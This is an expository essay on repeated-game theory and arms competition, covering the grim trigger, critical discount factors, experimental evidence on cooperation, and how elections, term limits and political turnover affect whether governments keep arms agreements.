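# Political time horizons and the limits of cooperation in arms competition

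## Arms competition as a repeated game and the discount factor

An arms competition is a rivalry in which states build up weapons, or the technology behind them, largely because the other side does. The American and Soviet missile programmes of the Cold War are the usual example, and the contest between the United States and China over advanced artificial intelligence is a current one. Both sides would often do better if both held back, since building costs a great deal and may leave the balance roughly where it was. But no court or police force can make states keep a promise, so restraint depends on what each side expects to lose later by breaking it.

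Presidents and parliaments face elections every few years, and if they care little about what happens after the next one, the prospect of later retaliation may not deter them from arming. Scholars disagree about whether elections have that effect and about how much patience matters. They use terms from the theory of repeated games, where the central quantity is the discount factor, δ, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now.

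### A single round

Suppose two states each choose between restraint and building. A state that builds while its rival holds back gets the temptation payoff, T. If both hold back, each gets the reward, R. If both build, each gets the punishment payoff, P, and a state that holds back while its rival builds gets the sucker's payoff, S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. With the values 5, 3, 1 and 0, the state choosing the row receives:

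| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Build** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A state that builds gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival builds. Building is therefore the better choice for each state whatever the other does. Both build and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Promising restraint beforehand doesn't change this, because a state that believed its rival's promise would gain more by building (2 points) than if it expected the rival to build (1 point).

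In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) lists arms levels among the issues that researchers have modeled as a repeated game. He also argues that the game describes the problem of enforcing a deal but leaves out the bargaining that produced it.

### Repetition and the grim trigger

Rivals usually have to choose more than once. For instance, two powers may leave each other's spy satellites alone because each expects to lose its own if it attacks. According to Fearon, such a threat of retaliation works only if states care enough about future payoffs and think future dealings are likely enough. Political scientists call this the shadow of the future.

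The simplest threat of this kind is the grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for ever after. Suppose the rival follows it. A state that always restrains collects R in every period, and the discounted total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A state that builds now collects T once. The rival then builds for good, the best reply is to go on building, and the state gets P in every later period:

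T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, δ*, which is the lowest discount factor at which cooperation is an equilibrium under a given punishment. In the example it is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A state with δ = 0.8 would get 15 from lasting restraint and 9 from building, so it holds back. At δ = 0.4 it would get 5 from restraint and 5.67 from building, so it builds.

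Cheating here gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later period. At δ = 0.5, those later losses are worth exactly 2 points today, the same as the gain, so 0.5 is the threshold for cooperation. If the payoff for cheating rises from 5 to 9, the threshold rises to 0.75, so cooperation requires much more patience when a weapon would give its first owner a large advantage. A more damaging arms race (a lower P) lowers the threshold because cheating leads to larger later losses.

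The threat is also credible because carrying it out is in each state's interest. Once restraint has broken down, each state expects the other to build, and its best response is to build as well. No harsher punishment is possible in this game, since a state can always secure at least P by building. So when the discount factor is below δ*, no threat within the game can keep both states restrained in every period.

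The folk theorem is the general result behind this. Sufficiently patient players in an indefinitely repeated game can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the others can force on it. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman 1971) covers only outcomes that give every player more than an equilibrium of the single round. The players punish a violation by returning to that equilibrium permanently, as in the grim trigger. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin 1986) extends the result to all feasible outcomes that give each player more than the worst the others can force on it. The extension matters little for two states in a prisoner's dilemma, because the worst a rival can force on a state is P, which is also what the state gets in the single-round equilibrium.

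For arms control, the 1986 proof adds a milder punishment, in which both players punish a violation for a fixed number of periods and then return to cooperation. Any lapse during the punishment restarts the count. In the running example, two periods of mutual building deter cheating if δ is at least 0.62, and three periods do so if δ is at least 0.55. A single period would never be enough, because the cheat gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 points only a period later. A temporary punishment can therefore deter cheating, but it requires more patient players.

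The theorem has conditions besides patience. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin require the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. Roughly, this means that one player can be rewarded without changing all the others' payoffs in step. In their example, three players always receive identical payoffs, so anyone who punishes suffers exactly as much as the culprit, and some outcomes that the theorem would otherwise allow cannot be sustained however patient the players are. The players must also see what the others did. If they observe only noisy results of each other's moves, the theorem can fail even with two players.

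### Known endings and uncertain ones

The argument so far assumes that neither state knows which round will be the last. Suppose instead that both know the game ends after ten rounds. In round ten, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both build. In round nine, both know they will build in round ten whatever they do now, so restraint would gain them nothing and both build again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the only equilibrium is for both to build in every round, however patient they are.

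A little doubt about the rival can stop this unravelling. Fudenberg and Maskin suppose there is a small probability, ε, that a player simply follows the cooperative rule, which is to restrain until someone builds and then build. Suppose a state in the example has v rounds left and does not discount future payoffs. If it builds now, it gets at most 5 + (v − 1). If it restrains until the rival builds, it gets 3v against a rule-follower and at least v − 1 against anyone else. Restraint is better once ε(2v + 1) ≥ 5. This condition holds when at least 25 rounds remain if the chance of facing a rule-follower is one in ten, and when at least 250 remain if the chance is one in a hundred.

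When people know which round is last, cooperation unravels, but only partially. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports an experiment in which 94 subjects played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty consecutive weekdays. The typical round of first defection moved earlier for several days, then stabilized after about a week. About 40% of the players cooperated steadily. Whether players know about the end also matters. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested language models in a repeated game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a maximum of fifteen rounds. The models were not told about the limit, and they cooperated in roughly nine out of ten choices through round fifteen.

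A contest with a constant chance of ending each year differs from one with a known end because it has no final round to reason back from. States face the same situation in every period the contest survives. The risk of ending has the same effect as impatience, since it lowers the value today of future payoffs. If the contest has a 90% chance of surviving each year, a state that would otherwise weigh next year's payoff at 0.95 acts as if δ were 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Experimenters rely on this equivalence when they study patience. They tell subjects that each round has, say, an 80% chance of leading to another, and treat 0.8 as δ.

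### The length of a period

So far a period has been any stretch of time. But a discount factor means nothing until somebody says how long the period is. The underlying impatience is better expressed as a discount rate, r, per unit of time, with δ = e^(−r × period length). For four annual rates (compounded continuously) the conversion gives:

| Discount rate per year | δ, one month | δ, one year | δ, four years |
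|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.887 |
| 10% | 0.992 | 0.905 | 0.670 |
| 20% | 0.983 | 0.819 | 0.449 |
| 50% | 0.959 | 0.607 | 0.135 |

A government that discounts at 20% a year is comfortably patient enough for the example's threshold of 0.5 when periods last a month or a year. With four-year periods it falls short, and its attitude to the future has not changed at all. Put the other way round, the highest annual rate compatible with restraint is about 17% for four-year periods, 69% for one-year periods and over 800% for one-month periods. (The comparison treats the payoffs as flows, so much per month or per year. Lengthening the period then scales all four of them alike and leaves δ* where it was.)

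A discount factor of δ = 0.9 corresponds to a discount rate of 2.6% a year if the period is four years, and 126% a year if it is one month. The relevant period is the detection lag, the time between a violation and the other side's response, because a cheat receives T until the rival responds. Nothing in the derivation supports using the electoral term instead.

### From possible to likely

When δ is above the threshold, lasting restraint is an equilibrium, but it is not the only one. Mutual building forever is an equilibrium at any δ, because a state that expects the other to keep building does best by building too. A δ above the threshold is therefore necessary for cooperation but not sufficient.

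The sucker's payoff, S, does not appear in the formula for δ* because the derivation assumed that the rival was playing the grim trigger. A state that isn't certain of this has to consider the risk that its rival will build while it holds back. Experimental economists often use a simple test called risk dominance, which restraint passes if it would still be the better choice against a rival equally likely to play the grim trigger or to build no matter what. In the example, restraint passes only if δ is at least 0.6. The confidence a state needs falls quickly as patience rises. At δ = 0.55 it must put the chance of a cooperative rival at about 69% before it will hold back, compared with about 14% at δ = 0.8.

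Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested both thresholds on pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Subjects played for money, with a fixed and known chance of another round, and each played many complete games, usually against changing partners. These are the shares who cooperated in the opening round:

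| | Cooperation not an equilibrium | Cooperation an equilibrium | Cooperation also risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 34% | 51% | 54% |
| Seventh game | 14% | 49% | 56% |
| Fifteenth game | 17% | 53% | 63% |

The left-hand column gives the theory its clearest support, since people start out fairly cooperative when δ is too low and learn not to be. The middle column gives much weaker support for using the threshold as a forecast, because about half of experienced subjects still defect at once in games where cooperation could be sustained. The averages also hide wide variation. In three sets of games with a continuation probability of 0.875, well above what equilibrium required, opening cooperation in the seventh game was 86% in one set and 30% and 35% in the others, where the payoffs made cooperation riskier or cheating more tempting. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that where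 cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, its rate is about the same as in one-shot games. For the running example, that would put the practical threshold at 0.6 or higher.

Patience matters a great deal once people know the game. By the survey's estimates for one set of payoffs, increasing the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 raises first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% among beginners, but from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth game. This complicates the analogy with arms control, since governments get few chances to play a whole arms race through and start again. Players in these experiments do use the grim trigger. Together with always defecting and tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move), it accounts for most of the strategies in 15 of the 17 sets of games for which researchers have estimated or elicited them.

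Recent experiments show that cooperation rates can differ widely at the same δ. In *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025) first asked subjects whether they would cooperate with someone who had already cooperated, and used the answers to sort them into "prosocial" and "selfish" groups. The groups then played twenty repeated games with payoffs of 25, 15, 10 and 0 euros. The experimenters set δ at 0.6, below the threshold of 0.67 needed for purely self-interested cooperation. Selfish groups cooperated 18% of the time and prosocial groups 72%. In a further experiment with δ above the threshold, the figures were 40% and 85%. The higher δ helped the selfish groups considerably, but they still cooperated much less than the prosocial groups had at the lower δ. One reading is that some players also valued cooperating with a cooperator, which the euro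 payoffs in the formula left out. Anyone who assigns payoffs to two governments also risks leaving out something they value.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, ran a laboratory experiment with 234 participants, using a δ of 0.8 and payoffs that put the threshold at only 0.35. Most participants played against an AI chatbot that nearly always opened by cooperating. Without communication, the humans cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%, with the same payoffs and δ. According to the experimenters, the chat changed what participants expected of their partner. Participants kept their promises to cooperate, but when the partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time, which raises doubts about arguments that rely on the grim trigger.

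People depart from the best policy even when they have no uncertainty about the other player. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2024) had people play a computer that they knew would follow the grim trigger. The right policy was to cooperate throughout when δ was above 0.5 and never when it was below. Student subjects did respond to the future, as opening cooperation rose from 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. Yet only about 2% followed the right policy throughout. Many cooperated at first and later defected because they guessed that the game was about to stop, although the chance of stopping was the same in every round.

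The number of players also affects cooperation. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, found that cooperation fell as groups grew, even when the critical discount factor was held constant. A two-state model may therefore overstate the prospects for cooperation in an arms competition with several serious competitors.

### Three kinds of short horizon

In these experiments, δ is the probability that the game continues, and nobody had to wait years for a payoff. Duffy and colleagues measured subjects' patience separately and found that it was correlated with cooperation among those who scored low on a reasoning test, even though, of the two, only the continuation probability was relevant to earnings. People confuse the two, and often do so when discussing politicians' short horizons. "Short horizons" can refer to pure time preference, the chance of losing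 office or present bias, each of which enters the calculation differently.

Pure time preference is impatience at a constant rate, r. A government with a high r values a benefit in ten years less than the same benefit next year simply because it comes later, even if no election is approaching. Because the rate is constant, a plan that looks best today will still look best when the time comes to carry it out, unless circumstances change.

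A leader who may lose office may not be there to collect future payoffs. If she counts only what happens while she is in power, she may neglect the future even if she has no time preference. Her effective discount factor is then δ multiplied by the probability that she will still be in office next period. The calculation is the same as for a game with a random ending, except that the contest continues for the state after it ends for the leader. A leader who also cares about her country after she leaves office, or about her party or reputation, has much less reason to discount in this way.

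Present bias is extra weight on the present over every later date, which makes a decision-maker's plans change as time passes. The usual way to write it is to multiply every future payoff by an additional factor β, below 1, on top of the ordinary δ. The grim-trigger comparison becomes

R + βδR / (1 − δ) ≥ T + βδP / (1 − δ),

and with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 it reduces to δ ≥ 1 / (1 + β). For β = 0.7 the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.59.

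A government with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.55 per year is considering a treaty that would start next year. Every payoff lies in the future, so β applies to all of them and cancels out. Discounted to next year using δ alone, lasting restraint is worth 6.67 and building 6.22, so the government signs in good faith. When the year arrives, the gain from building is immediate, and β reduces only the later payoffs, including the punishment. Restraint is now worth 5.57 and building 5.86, so the government builds, even though it has the same leader and its rival has kept to the treaty.

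## The case that elected governments are too impatient to cooperate

Arms agreements produce their benefits over decades, but the people who sign them hold office for a few years. On the pessimistic view, this mismatch is enough to stop elected governments from cooperating, however much their citizens care about the future.

The argument assumes that a leader counts only the payoffs her state receives while she is in office, and that she never returns after losing office. Her effective discount factor is therefore δ multiplied by her chance of still being in office next period.

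### An even chance of re-election

Suppose the leader's ordinary discount factor is 0.96 a year, a period lasts four years, and she has an even chance of winning each election. Her effective discount factor is

0.96⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 0.849 × 0.5 ≈ 0.42.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, restraint requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, and this leader's is 0.42. She builds because building is worth 5.74 to her and lasting restraint is worth 5.21. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the risk of losing the election. A leader certain of staying in office would have a factor of 0.85, and would have to discount the future at about 21% a year for impatience alone to lower it to 0.42.

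She would hold back if her chance of winning were at least 59%. If the payoff for cheating rose from 5 to 9, she would need at least an 88% chance. Restraint requires patience on both sides, so one impatient leader is enough to end it, even if the rival's ruler faces no elections and plans decades ahead.

The four-year period makes the pessimist's case much stronger, because it assumes that the rival responds to a violation only after the next election. This might happen if the violation stayed secret until then.

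### Final terms

A term limit removes even the 50% chance of staying in office. A leader in her final term has an effective discount factor of zero, so the threat of later retaliation cannot deter her.

The incentive to build in a final term also undermines restraint in the term before. A leader in the first of two terms knows that she will build in her second if she gets one. If the rival expects this, both states will build then whatever she does now, so restraint today gives up 2 points with no later benefit. She builds now even if a naive rival would keep trusting her, because cheating now is worth 5 + 0.42 × 1 ≈ 5.4, while restraint now and cheating later is worth 3 + 0.42 × 5 ≈ 5.1.

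There is some historical evidence that final terms are dangerous. Democracies almost never fight each other, but Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2017), in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace*, report that when at least one of two democracies has binding term limits, the pair is as prone to conflict as pairs that include an autocracy. *Democratic peace and electoral accountability*, which uses data on 177 countries from 1816 to 2001, also compares terms within countries and finds that where leaders may serve two terms, conflicts are less likely in the first than in the second.

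The comparison between countries is the weaker evidence, because term limits are common in presidential systems and rare in parliamentary ones, and the two systems differ in many other ways. Comparing terms within a country avoids that problem, although leaders who reach a second term are not a random sample of first-term leaders. Both comparisons concern armed conflict, which is quite different from breaking an arms agreement. They also only partly support the pessimistic case. A leader who cared only about what happened during her time in office would cheat in both terms, so something seems to restrain first-term leaders, most likely the wish to be re-elected.

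### What voters reward

Whether that wish restrains a leader depends on what voters reward. Suppose she has a 65% chance of winning each election. Her effective discount factor is then 0.55, and restraint is worth 6.70 to her against 6.23 for building. Now add a personal benefit from holding office, worth 10 a term whatever she does about arms. If arms policy doesn't affect votes, the extra benefit changes nothing. But if building would raise her chance of winning the next election from 65% to 68%, she builds. When office is valuable enough, a small electoral reward outweighs the whole strategic calculation. (A small electoral penalty for building would do as much for restraint.)

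Pessimists expect voters to reward arms building over restraint, because a new weapons programme is visible and the benefit of restraint is an arms race that doesn't happen. Disaster policy has a similar structure, and its results are easier to measure. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in American counties over the five elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief.

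Spending on disaster preparedness, such as flood protection, won no detectable votes, yet each dollar prevented an estimated $7.37 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

The word "myopic" in the title of Healy and Malhotra's paper is a little misleading. They found that spending in the year before an election won about as many votes as spending over the previous three years, so these voters weren't simply forgetting everything but the last few months. They rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not relief that benefited a community as a whole. That may be a bigger obstacle to arms control than ordinary short-sightedness would be, since an arms agreement pays nothing directly to individuals.

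Impatience also probably doesn't explain the missing reward. If the $7.37 arrived four years after the dollar was spent, a voter who knew about it would turn it down only if they discounted the future at 50% a year or more. It seems more likely that most voters didn't know about it.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey that asked 2,932 American adults whether the government should put spending on disaster prevention or disaster relief first. Of these, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Prevention stayed well ahead after respondents read a list of reasons to favor relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed about as often as other ballot measures, which makes it harder to dismiss the survey answers as insincere. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters hear a lot about relief, because it follows a newsworthy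 disaster, and very little about prevention.

The survey explained the choice to people before asking them about it, which real campaigns often don't do. Before an election, prevention that voters haven't heard of wins a leader no more votes than prevention they don't want. If voters lack information, a government can publicize what an agreement has prevented and an opposition can publicize a breach, but neither will help if voters don't care.

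### Parties that expect to return

The leader in the opening example never comes back after a defeat. Political parties do, and this makes their impatience quite different.

*Growth in the Shadow of Expropriation* (Aguiar and Amador, 2011) studies why some governments keep borrowing while their economies stagnate. The paper assumes that a party values public spending more when it is in power, perhaps because it then chooses what the money buys or can divert some of it to itself. In the model, parties lose and regain power at random.

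For example, take two parties that each have an even chance of governing in any future period, whoever governs now. Each values a unit of spending at 2 while in power and at 1 while in opposition. A unit today is worth 2 to the governing party. A unit next period is worth 1.5 on average, since the party may be in or out, and a unit in any later period is also worth 1.5. Leaving ordinary discounting aside, the weight on spending drops from 1 to 0.75 at the first step and then stays there. This is present bias with β = 0.75, and it comes entirely from turnover. (If the governing party has an advantage in keeping power, the drop is spread over several periods.)

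A ruler who is simply impatient, by contrast, discounts just as heavily between two distant periods as between this period and the next. The table gives the weights on payoffs in successive four-year terms, with the same ordinary discount factor of 0.85 per term and even odds at each election. It assumes that parties value arms payoffs the way they value spending.

| | Now | Next term | Two terms on | Three terms on | Four terms on | Equivalent constant factor |
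|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government without turnover** | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| **Party that values payoffs twice as much in power** | 1 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| **Party that values payoffs only in power** | 1 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| **Leader who values payoffs only in power and never returns** | 1 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.42 |

The last column comes from a formula in Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*. A player with present bias β and discount factor δ puts the same value on a permanent stream of payoffs as an ordinary player whose discount factor is

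βδ / (1 − δ + βδ).

The grim trigger deters a present-biased player exactly when this quantity is at least δ*. In the running example, δ* is 0.5, so both kinds of party hold back and only the leader builds.

The selfish party and the selfish leader apply the same discount, 0.42, to the next term. They behave differently because the grim trigger's punishment lasts forever and most of it falls in later terms. The party expects to be in power for half of those terms, so it cares about the damage, while the leader expects to be gone. Turnover matters more if the rival threatens only a temporary punishment. Two terms of mutual building would deter the government without turnover, but deterring the selfish party takes three terms, or twelve years.

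Aguiar and Amador reach a related conclusion about growth. In their model, foreign lenders permanently cut off a government that defaults or seizes investors' capital. If citizens discount at the world interest rate, the economy eventually reaches the efficient level of capital under any finite degree of political distortion, because every government discounts the distant future at that same rate. Turnover slows the process because each government is reluctant to pay down debt while in office. The arms-control counterpart would be a government that favors a long-run agreement but keeps postponing the expensive parts, such as dismantling weapons or closing factories.

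The equivalence in the table holds when players sustain full cooperation by threatening permanent punishment. More generally, Chade and colleagues show that present bias does extra harm, because players can sustain a smaller range of outcomes when β falls and δ rises just enough to keep the equivalent factor unchanged.

Arms competition may not fit the assumption about spending. An enemy missile threatens the opposition as much as the government, so a party has little reason to value security twice as much while in power. The contracts and jobs from a build-up fit better, since the government of the day decides where they go. If these benefits are a small part of the payoffs, β is close to 1 and turnover between parties hardly weakens the threat.

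A governing party with this kind of bias would like restraint to begin under its successor, and it can arrange that by signing a treaty. *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler) models environmental agreements and finds that more countries join than would if preferences were consistent over time, especially where politics is unstable and polarized. So turnover may produce more signatures, but not necessarily more compliance. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2020) predicts that leaders seeking re-election will promise more in environmental treaties than they would without elections, and that governments may not fully carry out those promises.

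There is also a psychological reason why distant commitments look more attractive than immediate ones. *International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons* (Krebs and Rapport, 2012) applies construal level theory to foreign policy. According to this theory, people think about distant events abstractly and focus on whether the goal is desirable, but think about near events concretely and focus on whether the goal is feasible. Leaders would therefore think of a safer world when pledging to stop producing a weapon in ten years, but of inspectors, angry contractors and possible cheating by the other side if the deadline were next month. A government could sign sincerely and balk later even if it does not discount the future heavily.

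Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, criticize political scientists for mostly applying the standard model of constant discounting and paying little attention to how people actually trade off present and future payoffs. But the psychological evidence does not show that elected governments are especially impatient, because nothing in construal level theory limits the effect to leaders who face voters, and it should apply to dictators as well.

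### Deals before an election

Elections affect which agreements leaders make as well as whether they keep them. Fearon called the first stage bargaining and the second enforcement.

*International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith 2022) models talks between a foreign power and a country where a dove and a hawk will compete in an election. In return for cooperation, the foreign power can demand either a moderate concession or a large one. The dove would accept either on its merits, but the hawk would accept only the moderate one, so a moderate deal would survive whoever won. If the large concession is in force and the hawk wins, she can credibly threaten to walk away, and the foreign power gives up the concession altogether to save the agreement. The dove has no such leverage, because he prefers making the large concession to having no agreement.

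Suppose the dove is in office, each candidate has an even chance, and the talks have no effect on the vote. With the payoffs that Melnick and Smith use as their running example, the foreign power's best offer changes as the election approaches:

- If the time before the election matters as much as the time after it, the foreign power demands the large concession and risks having to renegotiate.
- If the time after matters four times as much, it settles for the moderate deal.
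- If the time after matters ten times as much, it offers nothing and waits to see who wins.

In this last case, the two sides forgo cooperation that both would prefer to no deal, regardless of how patient the dove is. The foreign power holds back because an agreement now would bind it, and it could soon be dealing with a dove who has no election ahead of him.

Agreement can become harder still when voters care about the talks and look ahead. A hawk then has an electoral advantage because she can get better terms after the election than a dove could. Accepting the moderate deal would remove that advantage, because the deal would stay the same whoever won. If she values office highly enough, she rejects a lasting deal that both she and the foreign power like. In some circumstances she even prefers the large concession, which she dislikes, because voters know that only she could get out of it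 later.

Melnick and Smith's model is good support for the claim that elections delay and distort agreements, but weaker support for the claim that they prevent them. In the model, the two sides always have an agreement after the election, so waiting only delays it, though the delay may still matter if they are building weapons meanwhile. Elections can also improve the terms, because a dove who fears hawkish voters will refuse to make a large concession and will bargain harder. Melnick and Smith, who use the Iran nuclear deal to illustrate the model, conclude that elections have no simple overall effect on negotiations.

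### Leaders who care about what follows

The 0.42 in the opening example depends on the leader giving no weight to what happens after she leaves office. To see how much this matters, let λ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that she puts on her country's payoffs after that.

Let p be her chance of winning each election. After t elections she is still in office with probability pᵗ, and a payoff at that time has a weight of δᵗ × [pᵗ + λ(1 − pᵗ)]. Added up over all future terms, the weights come to

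(1 − λ) × δp / (1 − δp) + λ × δ / (1 − δ).

Cheating gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later term, so she holds back if this sum is at least 1. With δ = 0.85 per term and p = 0.5, the two fractions are about 0.74 and 5.64. At λ = 0 the sum is 0.74, so she builds. The sum reaches 1 when λ is only 0.053.

A leader who cares about her country's future after she leaves just 5% as much as she cares about it while in office will therefore keep the agreement. The figure is so low because she expects to spend few terms in power and the country has all the later ones. Other cases demand more of her:

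| | Smallest λ, even chance of re-election | Smallest λ, final term |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheating pays 5** | 5% | 18% |
| **Cheating pays 9** | 46% | 53% |

With ordinary payoffs, elected governments are too impatient to cooperate only if their leaders are almost completely indifferent to what they leave behind. When the prize for cheating is large, leaders need only care about half as much, which is easier to believe. The prize could be that large for a technology that gives its first owner a lasting advantage.

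The calculation also assumes that her successors will keep the agreement. If she expects both sides to drop it as soon as she leaves, restraint today can't protect anything after that date. Her concern for the future then doesn't affect her choice, and her effective discount factor returns to 0.42.

The other important assumption is that the rival takes four years to respond. If the rival instead responds after one year, and the payoffs are annual, even a leader with λ = 0 who faces an election at even odds at the end of this year would keep the agreement. Cheating would gain her 2 points but lose her about 6.3 over the later years she could expect to spend in office. She would still keep the agreement, narrowly, if the payoff from cheating rose from 5 to 9. A leader in the last year of a final term has no later years in office to lose, so with the payoff from cheating at 5, she would keep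 the agreement only if λ were at least 4%.

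## The case that elections make governments more reliable partners

The leader with an even chance of re-election built weapons because building was worth 5.74 to her and restraint 5.21. That calculation assumed that cheating had no effect on her chances at the next election. If voters always dismiss a leader who breaks an agreement, cheating brings her 5 and nothing afterwards, while restraint is still worth 5.21. She therefore keeps the agreement, although she is no more patient than before.

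The optimistic view of elections is that they give leaders more to lose when cooperation breaks down. A ruler who can't lose office suffers only as much as the country does, whereas an elected leader can also lose her job.

### Renewable mandates

*Policymakers' horizon and the sustainability of international cooperation* (Conconi and Sahuguet, 2009) models two countries that play a prisoner's dilemma forever. Their leaders serve fixed terms, which voters can renew. An earlier version, *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation* (Sahuguet and Conconi, 2005), staggers the terms so that the two countries vote at different times. In both versions, leaders who have to win re-election can sustain cooperation more easily than rulers who stay in office whatever they do.

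A simplified version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how this can happen. Terms last two years, one country votes in odd years and the other in even years, and leaders count only the payoffs they receive in office. Voters re-elect leaders who have kept the agreement and vote out those who have broken it.

If leaders cannot be re-elected, a leader's second year is always her last, so she builds arms that year. Because the elections are staggered, one of the two leaders is always in her second year, so the two countries never hold back in the same year. Sahuguet and Conconi likewise find that full cooperation is possible only if leaders can run for re-election.

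When re-election is possible, a leader who cheats in her second year gets 5 and then loses office. Lasting restraint is worth 3 / (1 − δ), so she holds back if δ is at least 0.4. Cheating in the first year is more attractive, because she gets 5 immediately and another 1 from the arms race in her second year. She resists if 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ, which requires δ to be at least 0.45. The agreement has to survive both years, so the critical discount factor is 0.45. An immortal ruler needs 0.5, because he keeps getting 1 a year after cheating, while the dismissed leader gets nothing.

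The advantage shrinks with longer mandates because dismissal is further away. With four-year mandates the threshold is 0.49, but it falls to 0.42 if holding office is itself worth 10 points a year.

In this version, the temptation to cheat is greatest just after an election. There is some evidence of the same pattern in war. Conconi and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Kurt Gaubatz, who found that democracies start conflicts early in the electoral cycle.

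All this assumes that voters judge a leader's whole record. Conconi and Sahuguet also consider voters with a recency bias, who give most weight to the latest results. Leaders may then collude to win re-election, at the expense of cooperation between their countries. For example, they could take turns. The leader who faces an election this year builds while the other holds back, and next year they swap. Each country gets 5 in its election year and 0 in the other, an average of 2.5 instead of 3, but each leader faces the voters right after a good year.

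Term limits remove the reason to collude, so Conconi and Sahuguet conclude that they may help cooperation when voters are biased in this way. But limits also remove the threat of dismissal, so they can help only if leaders have some other reason to hold back, such as concern for what they leave behind. Conconi and colleagues summarize research on domestic policy by Smart and Sturm suggesting that politicians follow their own preferences more closely when office is worth less to them. A term limit might therefore also free a president who privately favors restraint but fears hawkish voters.

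### Punishing the leader and forgiving the country

McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, offer an explanation for why voters would dismiss a leader even though her cheating brought the country a payoff of 5 instead of 3. In their model, the other side punishes the leader who cheated for as long as she stays in power, then starts afresh with her successor. They call this the agent-specific grim trigger. Citizens see what happened in each period and decide whether to keep their leader or replace her at a cost, K.

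Citizens who keep a cheat get P in every later period. If they replace her, they pay K once and get R from then on. Replacing her is worthwhile if

K ≤ δ(R − P) / (1 − δ).

With the usual payoffs, this is the same as δ ≥ K / (K + 2), so the harder it is for citizens to remove a leader, the more patient they must be to do it.

The leader gets a personal benefit, B, in each period she holds office, and she still cares about her country's payoffs after leaving. If citizens will dismiss her for cheating, she gains T − R once and loses B in every later period. She therefore keeps the agreement if

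δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − R + B).

With B = 10, that is 2/12, or about 0.17. If replacing her costs too much, citizens keep her even after she cheats, and the ordinary threshold of 0.5 applies. Combining the two conditions shows how the cost of replacement changes the critical discount factor:

| Cost of replacing a leader (K) | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|
| **0.25** | 0.17 |
| **0.5** | 0.20 |
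| **1** | 0.33 |
| **1.5** | 0.43 |
| **2 or more** | 0.50 |

Elections make leaders easy to replace, which keeps K small, while removing a dictator may take a civil war. Easy replacement makes even more difference when the temptation to cheat is large. If the payoff for cheating rises from 5 to 9, the threshold goes up to 0.75 under the ordinary grim trigger, but only to 0.38 when K is 0.25.

Citizens in this model may want their leader to cheat. With K at 0.5, the country gets 4.5 in the period when she cheats and they replace her, and then 3 again, so it gains overall. They dismiss her anyway because that restores cooperation. McGillivray and Smith consider whether citizens could promise to compensate her for losing office, but they rule this out, partly because foreign leaders would expect to be cheated and would refuse to cooperate.

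The threat to punish one leader is also easier to believe than the ordinary grim trigger. Permanent punishment hurts both sides, so both have a reason to call it off once it has started. When the punishment is aimed at one leader, both sides have already agreed that it ends when that leader is replaced.

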